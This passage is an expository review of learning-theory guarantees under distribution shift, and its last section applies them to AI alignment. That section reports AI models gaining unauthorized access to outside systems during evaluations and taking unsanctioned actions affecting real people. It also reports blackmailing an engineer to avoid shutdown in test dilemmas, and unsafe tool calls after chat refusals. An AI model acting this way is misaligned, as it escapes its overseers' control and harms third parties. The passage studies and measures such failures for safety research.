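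Fang and colleagues prove that if all pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions are allowed, OOD detection isn't learnable for any class that offers more than one way to divide the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. Even if the two distributions can't overlap, no algorithm succeeds on all pairs when the class has a finite VC dimension, contains for each input a hypothesis that flags it as unfamiliar, and sets no limit on how many inputs a hypothesis may accept. A finite VC dimension guarantees success in ordinary supervised learning, but here it means that the class is too simple to separate every such pair.

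Detectors based on standard neural networks can learn non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network suffices. Digital images meet this condition, but meeting it can have little practical value, because a learner could succeed by accepting only inputs it has already seen. If the familiar inputs were spread evenly over half of the 10³⁰ possible 10-by-10 grids of black and white pixels, seeing 90% of them would take more than 10³⁰ examples.

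Other conditions for success restrict the distributions:

- If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and the input space is bounded, the exact requirement is compatibility. For each familiar distribution, a single hypothesis must come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on the familiar inputs and also on every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany them.
- It is also enough, for a class of finite dimension, if some hypothesis makes no errors and the two distributions together cover a known region of finite size without large gaps or concentrations. A part of the region without training examples is then probably unfamiliar.
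- If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a fixed distance apart in a bounded space, a detector that measures the distance to nearby training examples succeeds.

Fang and colleagues prove similar results for another common measure of success, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works universally. They leave open whether and when detection can work for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

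### When the sample size may depend on the data

In these results, one sample size must be enough for every allowed pair. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability. They compare it with a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the learner must eventually stop collecting examples and then succeed with high probability, but the number of examples may depend on the unknown distribution.

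Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance of 1 apart, and the learner accepts every input within 1 of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it may flag familiar ones. If the familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 100, we can divide the range into 100 intervals of length 1. One example in an interval is enough for the learner to accept the whole interval, so it can only flag familiar inputs in intervals without examples. After 1,000 examples, these intervals contain on average at most 3.7% of familiar inputs, however the inputs are distributed. With 10 features that each range from 0 to 10, the same argument needs about 10¹⁶ examples to give the same bound.

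If the familiar region can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough. But the learner can keep collecting examples until hardly any fresh familiar ones fall outside the region it accepts. The table gives the results under several assumptions, all of which also require that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap.

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
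|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Minimum distance | yes | if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| Smooth density of familiar or of unfamiliar inputs | yes | if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| Convex familiar region | no | no |
| Convex familiar region, and familiar inputs have a density | yes | no |

A smooth density has a similar effect to a minimum distance between the two kinds of input. Because the density can't jump, it falls gradually to zero at the edge of its region, so few inputs of that kind lie near the other kind.

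If the familiar region is convex, every point between familiar inputs is familiar too, so the learner can accept the smallest convex region that contains its training examples. This method can fail if the inputs concentrate on the edge. Suppose 99% of familiar inputs lie on a circle and 1% inside it. The convex region around any finite sample touches the circle only at the sample points, so the learner rejects about 99% of new familiar inputs. Requiring the inputs to have a probability density rules this out, because the edge then has probability zero.

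The result in the first row of the table disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They had proposed that any class learnable in the ordinary sense is enough for OOD detection if some hypothesis always separates the two kinds of input perfectly. Suppose all unfamiliar inputs equal one number x between 0 and 1, which never occurs among the familiar inputs. A detector only has to flag x, and the class of such detectors has a VC dimension of 1. But infinitely many candidates for x remain after any finite sample. For non-overlapping pairs in general, Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α). When α = 10%, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input already gives a risk of 10%.

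They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like those in the table. This is plausible, but the learner must know the minimum distance or the degree of smoothness in advance. It can't infer from familiar examples how far away the nearest unfamiliar input will be.

### Abstaining on single inputs

Unlabeled test inputs make the problem easier. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q the test distribution. The learner receives n labeled training examples and n unlabeled test inputs. It returns a hypothesis h and a set of inputs on which to use it, and it abstains everywhere else. The labeling rule belongs to the hypothesis class and is the same in training and at test, but the two input distributions may be arbitrary. With high probability, the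 learner must achieve

P_test(h is wrong and the learner doesn't abstain) ≤ ε, and P_train(the learner abstains) ≤ ε.

The second condition rules out a learner that always abstains. It limits abstention on training inputs because no limit at test is possible in general. If every test input is unfamiliar, the learner may have to abstain on all of them. The condition also limits abstention on test inputs that resemble the training data. For example, if ε = 1%, abstentions on inputs whose test density is at most 10 times their training density make up no more than 10% of all test cases. The total abstention rate at test is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the training and test input distributions.

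The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Find a hypothesis h that fits all the training examples.
2. Search for another hypothesis in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree. Repeat the search, counting only disagreements on test inputs that remain, until it finds nothing.

The true labeling rule agrees with h on every training example, so the search always includes it. When the search ends, the true rule can disagree with h outside the abstention region on at most a fraction ε of the test sample. Each round adds more than a fraction ε of the test sample to the abstention region, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, and an argument like the one for VC bounds shows that it almost never abstains on new inputs from the training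 distribution.

In the pixel example, suppose h is x, the class also contains x XOR y, and many test photos have a yellow pixel. Rejectron then abstains on all of those photos, which is right because the training data can't determine their labels.

For VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is at most 2ε* and the abstention rate on training inputs is at most ε*, where

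ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For straight lines in the plane, d is 3. With 10,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the error is at most 32% and the abstention rate at most 16%. With a million of each, these limits fall to 3.7% and 1.9%. The order √(d/n) is the best possible for some classes, whereas ordinary learning achieves d/n when a perfect hypothesis exists. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 1% therefore requires 30,000 labeled examples instead of 300.

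A version of the theorem covers an adversary who chooses the test inputs after seeing h. Such an adversary can find one photo that h gets wrong and send it thousands of times. A learner that decides when to abstain before it sees the test inputs can't defend against this. With Rejectron, the repeated photo makes the true rule disagree with h on a large share of the test inputs, and the search will detect that. The drawback is that the learner must collect a batch of test inputs before it decides.

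Label noise weakens the guarantee. If the best hypothesis has an error rate of η in training and at test, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below order √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%. The learner may also abstain mainly on one group of people. For tasks such as classifying gender from photos, where the training data may contain few dark-skinned faces, Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse data or perhaps not using machine learning.

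### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron has to find the hypothesis with the fewest errors on given data, which can take too long even for halfspaces. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for algorithms that are fast from start to finish. In their model, TDS learning, the learner sees labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs. It either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a hypothesis. Each of two conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

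- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the hypothesis has a test error of at most ε.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that rejects everything, but it is a weak requirement. A complete learner can still reject every test set that differs from the training data in some harmless way, such as having slightly brighter photos.

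Even in simple cases, the number of samples needed to check whether the two input distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of features. Like the HΔH-divergence, a TDS learner's test can ignore differences that don't affect its hypothesis. For example, suppose a halfspace in the plane is bounded by a line through the origin, and the training data determine the line's direction to within 1 degree. The label is then uncertain only in two wedges of 2 degrees each, which contain 1.1% of training inputs if the training distribution is the same in all directions. The learner counts the test inputs in the wedges. If the wedges contain 1% of test inputs, the error is at most about 1%, but if they contain 30%, the learner rejects.

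For more complicated rules, the learner compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k features. If the training and test inputs have the same moments, every low-degree polynomial has the same average under both. This includes the squared difference between two polynomials, so polynomials that are close in training are also close at test. The learner rejects if any moment differs too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts its sign. This works if every rule in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close on average.

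The table gives the order of the running time for d features, leaving out constants and smaller factors in the exponents. Log-concave distributions include bell curves and uniform distributions over convex regions.

| Rules | Training inputs | Label noise allowed? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | log-concave, equal variance in all directions | yes | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
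| All halfspaces | Gaussian | no | d^(ln(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | yes | d^(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | random bits | yes | d^(ln(s/ε)) |

For 100 features and ε = 0.1, the second row gives about 40,000 steps and the third gives 10²⁰⁰. All the algorithms need these assumptions about the training inputs, but they need no assumptions about the test inputs.

With label noise, soundness guarantees only that the test error is at most a constant times the joint error λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the dependence on λ. If every label flips after training but the input distribution stays the same, completeness requires the learner to accept, even though nearly all its predictions are now wrong.

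Certifying a rule can also be much harder than learning it. For convex regions and Gaussian training inputs, known algorithms learn in time of order 2^√d, again leaving out smaller factors in the exponent, but every TDS learner needs time of order 2^d. With 100 features, 2^√d is about 1,000 and 2^d is about 10³⁰. Stavropoulos finds a similar gap in the amount of data, using a version of soundness that limits the shift multiaccuracy error. If the class's Rademacher complexity on m inputs, which measures how well it can fit random signs, is more than a constant times ε, a TDS learner of this kind needs at least order √m examples, even without label noise. Ordinary learning can sometimes succeed with far fewer.

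### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to networks that predict numbers. Error here is the root mean squared error. If the learner accepts, its test error is at most the lowest training error of any network in the class, plus λ, plus ε.

For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which turn a weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε. The training inputs must be bounded, and their high moments can't be too large compared with their low ones. Deeper networks take much longer. For very general units, the exponent in the running time roughly doubles with each additional layer and grows in proportion to 1/ε. The algorithm fits a function built from polynomials instead of training the network by gradient descent,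 so the guarantee doesn't cover networks trained in the usual way.

The test inputs may again have any distribution, but the test labels can't be too extreme. If one prediction in a million is off by 10,000, the root mean squared error is at least 10, yet a sample of 10,000 test inputs would probably contain no such case. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such limit on the labels is necessary.

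### Rejecting a set is as hard as rejecting a point

PQ learning seems to require more than TDS learning, because the learner has to identify which inputs are the problem. Turning a PQ learner into a TDS learner is easy. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner on the test set and rejects the set if the PQ learner abstains on many inputs. Otherwise, it accepts the set and treats the abstentions as possible errors.

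*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse by turning any TDS learner that works for every training distribution into a PQ learner, with only a polynomial increase in running time. If the TDS learner accepts, its hypothesis is good enough for all inputs, and if it rejects, the rejection contains information about which inputs are unusual.

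Suppose the TDS learner receives a test set of 1,000 inputs. It accepts 99% of the time if they all come from the training distribution and 49% of the time if they all come from the test distribution. If we replace inputs from the training distribution with inputs from the test distribution one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. Putting a new input in that position and running the learner therefore tells us which distribution the input came from slightly better than chance.

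The PQ learner uses this weak test to divide the inputs into regions, runs the TDS learner again within each region, and repeats. Each region ends up in one of the following states:

- The TDS learner accepts, and the PQ learner uses its hypothesis there.
- The region contains almost only test inputs, and the PQ learner abstains there. This costs little, because few training inputs fall in the region.
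- The region contains almost only training inputs. Any prediction will do, because few test inputs fall in it.

Because of the equivalence, known hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. Without noise, ordinary learning of halfspaces takes polynomial time for any distribution. But TDS learning of halfspaces to accuracy ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of regions bounded by about 1/ε halfspaces. When the paper appeared in May 2026, it was a long-standing open question whether even regions bounded by two halfspaces could be learned in polynomial time.

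Requiring all inputs to keep a clear distance from the boundary doesn't seem to help. Rules of the form "all of these bits are 1" have this property, and a fast TDS learner for them would solve another old problem, learning rules of the form "all of these bits are 1, or all of those, or…". These results suggest that the earlier algorithms needed their assumptions about the training inputs, though they don't prove that fast TDS learners are impossible.

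Klivans and colleagues also show that label queries avoid the difficulty. Before seeing any test inputs, the learner may choose arbitrary points and ask for their labels. For a halfspace through the origin, it queries random points, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. This average is a vector almost exactly perpendicular to the boundary. The learner then predicts for inputs clearly on one side and abstains on those close to the boundary.

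If most training inputs are close to the boundary, the learner first transforms the space to move a reasonable share of them away from it. It then repeats the procedure on the inputs that remain. With 100 features, about 2,100 rounds are enough to leave at most 0.5% of the training sample without a prediction. With high probability, all the learner's predictions are correct under any test distribution. This guarantee is stronger than PQ learning requires.

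However, the learner must be able to query any point, including ones that neither distribution would produce. In the pixel example, a person could easily label a photo with a yellow pixel. But the halfspace algorithm queries random points, and if the features are pixels, nobody can label a random pattern as a cat or a dog.

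## How do the guarantees compare with what trained networks do?

Most of the worked examples so far used thresholds, halfspaces or short lists of hypotheses. Deep networks are a harder test because a theorem can be true of a network and still give an error limit above 100%, and a training method based on the theorem can do worse than ordinary training.

### Putting numbers into the bounds

Papers that prove a bound for domain adaptation rarely compute it. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 such bounds, and none of the original papers computed its bound in full. Most of the bounds contain λ or a similar unobservable term, and many contain a maximum over all hypotheses that is intractable for neural networks. Under covariate shift and overlap, only three have no unobservable terms.

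Breitholtz and Johansson put these three bounds into PAC-Bayes form and added a fourth that needs test labels. They then designed two tasks to be easy for the theory. In the first, the training data mix plain handwritten digits with digits blended into photographs, in proportions that depend on the digit, and the test data are the remaining images. In the second, the training data are one collection of chest X-rays plus 20% of another, and the test data are the rest of that other collection. The largest density ratio in both tasks is about 11.

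All four bounds were still vacuous on both tasks with an ordinary prior. Some fell below 100% with a prior learned from data, for which the network trains briefly on part of the sample and the rest serves to evaluate the bound. The importance weighting bound shows why this matters:

test risk ≤ (weighted training error)/γ + B·[D + ln(1/δ)]/[2γ(1 − γ)m].

B is the largest density ratio, m is the number of examples, γ is a constant between 0 and 1, and D measures how far training moved the network from its prior. With B = 11, m = 50,000, γ = ½ and a weighted error of 5%, the bound at 95% confidence is 230% for D = 5,000 and about 15% for D = 100. The first bound is vacuous because the shift multiplies the sampling term by B; without that factor, the bound would have been 30%.

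The tightest bound was the one that needs test labels. The importance weighting bound was only slightly looser, and it was the tightest that a user could compute. With overlap, the expected weighted error equals the test risk, so this bound has little slack when D is small. A related bound multiplies every loss by 11, including losses on inputs that are rare at test time. The fourth bound adds a distance between the two sets of images. This distance was large and didn't depend on the network.

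These results are close to a best case. Breitholtz and Johansson assumed that the weights were known exactly, and they point out that many standard benchmarks have no overlap. The guarantee also covers the average over a distribution of networks, not a single network. Because D grows during training, the bound wasn't lowest when the network did best on the test data.

### Replacing the worst case with a critic

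Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get smaller numbers from a different assumption. If h is the network's classifier and f is the true labeling rule, then

test risk = training risk + [P_test(h ≠ f) − P_train(h ≠ f)].

The bracket is unknown because f is. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with h on training inputs as often as possible and disagrees with it on test inputs as often as possible. They assume that the true rule doesn't produce a larger bracket than the critic does. The test risk is then at most the measured training risk plus the critic's bracket, plus a sampling term of

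√[(n + 4m)·ln(1/δ)/(2nm)]

for n labeled training examples (held out from training) and m unlabeled test inputs. With 10,000 of each and 99% confidence, this term is 0.034.

The critic's bracket estimates the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy from the theory of distances, so the new part is the assumption that replaces λ. The critic is only a linear function of the network's features or of its output scores. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that if no simple rule consistent with the training labels would make h fail, then h probably doesn't fail. In the pixel example, if h is x, the bound for yellow-pixel photos is 100%, as it should be, provided the critic can represent x XOR y. Otherwise the bound can be close to zero whatever the true labels are.

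The tests covered 11 image benchmarks and networks trained in several ways. The table compares the method with two earlier ones that estimate the error from the network's confidence. "Valid" is the share of cases in which the true error didn't exceed the predicted one, and "gap" is the average distance between the two, in percentage points.

| Method | Valid, domain-adversarial networks | Valid, other networks | Gap, other networks |
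|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 |
| Critic on output scores | 75.0% | 98.9% | 15.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 18.3% | 30.0% | 6.7 |
| Average confidence | 1.7% | 12.2% | 10.6 |

The confidence methods are designed to give accurate estimates rather than safe ones, so their low validity isn't surprising. But they usually underestimated the error, especially when it was large.

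Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker results for domain-adversarial networks, because such training removes the differences between training and test features that a critic would use. In the earlier example by Zhao and colleagues, every critic's bracket is zero, so the bound is 0% plus the sampling term, even though the true test error is 100%.

Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so nobody can confirm it for a new distribution without test labels. The evidence for it is a good record on image benchmarks. The critic must also be close to the best one available, because a critic that is too weak makes the bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that minimizing the smoother losses people use to train critics need not maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data.

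### A guarantee for a language model

Language models have far more weights than these image classifiers, but fine-tuning may change those weights in a way that takes few bits to describe. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply this idea to models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, and then trained a student model to imitate the result while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Describing the student's update takes about 3,400 to 8,000 bits.

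The union bound from the first section applies because an update of C bits is roughly a choice among 2^C hypotheses. For mathematics, C is 7,726 and there are 456,285 training problems, so the penalty is about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Measuring the student's accuracy on a subsample of 4,096 problems adds about 2 more. If the update could set all four billion weights freely at 16 bits each, the penalty would exceed 20,000 percentage points.

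Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. This guarantee is for new problems from the training distribution. For any other distribution, Zhu and colleagues require a labeled sample from it, and their bound becomes

accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n))·√[ln(2/δ)/2m],

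where m is the number of new problems and n the number of answers sampled for each. With m = 4,096 and n = 64, the penalty is 2.4 points.

The bound no longer depends on the training data or the size of the update, because the model was fixed before the new sample was drawn. It is Hoeffding's inequality applied to a test set. It is useful for measuring transfer between subjects, which varied widely. The student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, while the student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy on mathematics 4.0 points below the original model's. But the bound can't predict transfer to a subject that has no labeled problems.

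### Do the methods beat ordinary training?

A training method can work even if the bound that inspired it is vacuous. For several years, papers on domain generalization (learning from several environments to do well in a new one) reported steady gains over ordinary training on pooled data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) objected in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that these papers used different data sets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so their results weren't comparable. They built a common test, DomainBed, and used it to compare 14 algorithms on seven image data sets. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that most of the earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) recounts that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat many of the specialized methods.

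Recent results are similar for complicated shifts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models on data sets held out of training. Seven standard remedies, including domain-adversarial training, changed the results by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points, and none closed an 8.4-point gap. The tuning was not exhaustive, so better settings may exist.

The methods do better when one simple feature is strongly misleading. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over ordinary training of 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Colored MNIST, using very few unlabeled test inputs. On the same benchmarks, some older adaptation methods did worse than ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) similarly found that on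 medical data, specialized methods were significantly better only when the spurious correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than an ordinary model on data without the spurious feature.

Sample size matters too. In a version of Colored MNIST from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training by 3 points with 500 training examples (72% against 69%), but by only 1 point with 2,000 (91% against 90%). The same paper suggests that these methods have more difficulty with benchmarks like DomainBed because the shifts in them are subtle and involve many features.

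Winning one benchmark isn't enough reason to choose a method. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods' scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with their scores on NICO++, another image benchmark. Yu, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) that the usual protocol may also leak information about the test data. When a method only matches ordinary training, the method may be ineffective, or the benchmark may contain no harmful shift.

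### Accuracy on the line

A loose bound could still rank models correctly. In the HΔH bound, the divergence and λ are the same for every hypothesis in a class, so the bound ranks hypotheses by their training risk alone. On many benchmarks this ranking is almost perfect, although the bound does not imply that it should be.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution against its accuracy on shifted data. They used a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale, the models often lie close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

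| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) to a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photos of 1,000 kinds of object) to a newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos to new camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Same, models without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

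Changing the settings, the length of training or the number of training examples usually moved a model along the line rather than off it. Models on the line can still lose accuracy under the shift. For example, if the line has slope 1 on probit axes and passes through 95% on the training distribution and 85% on the test distribution, a model with 90% on the first has about 75% on the second, and one with 98% has about 93%.

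Bounds based on distance limit only how far the two accuracies can differ, so they allow any pattern within that limit. The regularity is therefore a fact about these models and data sets that the bounds do not imply. Using it for prediction requires labeled test data to find the line and the assumption that the next model will lie on it.

Some properties of the trained network may also help predict its generalization gap under distribution shift. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether measures that predict this gap on i.i.d. data still do so on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Many measures of sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly) remained positively correlated with the gap. The test used artificial corruptions and kept the same classes, so it doesn't show how the measures behave when a spurious feature's correlation with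 the label reverses.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found shifts without a clear line. One was in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test tumor detection at a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The census experiment, in which accuracy fell in Texas but hardly changed in California, was another exception.

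The relation can even be negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17, using ten random seeds for each network and training for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, the versions that did better at familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The pattern was clearer among 24,000 further classifiers trained to rely on different features. The team also found inverse relations, to some extent, on four of five other data sets.

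Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and combined all ten networks. The usual practice of choosing the model with the best accuracy on the training distribution also hides the pattern, because it discards the models that would do best on other distributions.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative, and proves a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under shift. A strong spurious feature can have a similar effect by leading the model to rely less on the features that matter.

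### Do benchmarks with a line test for spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line reveals a flaw in the benchmarks. If a spurious feature helps on the training distribution but hurts on the test distribution, models that rely on it more should be more accurate on the first and less accurate on the second. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose this reliance and show that the line disappears when the conditions hold, but most of the leading data sets they audited show the line.

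Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example about detecting collapsed lungs. In one set of X-rays, many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on a test set in which most ill patients have one, but it can miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

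The argument undermines the use of these benchmarks as evidence that ordinary training is robust to spurious features or that specialized methods are unnecessary. The line can still be useful. For example, a company that classifies next year's satellite images may face much the same shift as the benchmark, and more accurate models will then probably serve it better. The audit also doesn't measure how often deployed models encounter a harmful reversal.

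A single benchmark can contain both patterns. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution tend to have lower accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set.

Suppose model A has 90% accuracy on the training distribution and model B has 95%. On 55% of the shifted examples, A's accuracy is 60% and B's is 50%. On the remaining 45%, A's is 60% and B's is 90%. Overall, A's accuracy on the shifted examples is 60% and B's is 68%, so the benchmark shows a rising line even though B is less accurate on the group containing most of the examples. A search for such groups will find some by chance, but the examples within each group here were also similar in meaning, so chance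 is a less likely explanation. A hospital that cares about untreated patients would have to test the model on them separately.

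## What do these guarantees say about the behavior alignment is concerned with?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. One of its main concerns is a model that behaves well throughout training and testing but badly in use, where the stakes are higher, the tools are more powerful, or the model has an opportunity to do harm that it never had in testing. This concern has the same form as the pixel example. Let x be the acceptable choice between two actions, and let y be 1 only when a harmful action would have real effects. If y is 0 in every test, a model that follows x and a model that follows x XOR y choose the same action every time they are tested.

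### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Passing three million tests without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below one in a million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests could still fail 1,000 times. Supporting a rate below one in a billion would take three billion tests.

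This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. If the three million tests are variations on 300 scenarios, and the model treats all variations of a scenario alike, there are effectively only 300 tests and the limit rises to 1%. A difference between tests and real use can matter even more. Suppose the model always fails in a situation that makes up one in ten million tests but one in 1,000 real uses. There is a 74% chance that three million tests never include that situation, yet the failure rate in use is 1,000 times the supposed limit.

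Rates of real incidents also depend on which cases we count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, or one incident per 120 million. But three of the incidents came to light through an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which the model might have had internet access, or one per 47,000. The second rate is more relevant to models doing such work online, although all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by one partner.

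Showing that a problem exists takes far fewer tests than ruling one out. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 10% to 36%. This interval applies only to runs like these, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

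### From the coin to the right-hand wall

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a failure of this kind in the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization because the agent could still avoid obstacles but used this skill to pursue the wrong goal.

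Such a shift can also be hard to detect. In later experiments with CoinRun and a maze game, Trinh, Plaut and colleagues found that sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors did worse than the simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without solving it.

### From chat to tools

The shift is larger when language models send emails or run code instead of only answering questions. Anthropic tests for misbehavior in this setting with fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the Claude 4 models' failures on these tests largely to the fact that nearly all safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools.

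They gave Claude Sonnet 4 additional training of several kinds and measured how often it still misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with the assistant also reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
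| Chats in which a user with a dilemma asks for advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice chats worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model only gave advice in the chats. None of the theorems so far predicts this. It is encouraging because the training data were so unlike the test.

Training on close copies of a test lowers the measured rate of misbehavior but makes the test a less reliable guide to behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training data. The experimental model trained on advice chats also did better on a broader assessment than those trained on dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other scenarios,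 and Anthropic has since found concerning behavior in new simulated deployments.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between chat and tool use in five open-weight models. They wrote matching chat and tool-use versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The last two columns of the table cover only requests that the model refused in chat.

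| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all system prompts | Unsafe tool call, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Access to tools doesn't explain the whole gap, because the tool versions also name specific tools and so differ in wording. The models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, a chat test would have counted all of these requests as successes. A bound based on distance wouldn't have helped, since a domain classifier can separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly by checking for tool definitions.

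Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. When this pattern was weaker, unsafe tool calls were more likely in all five models. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

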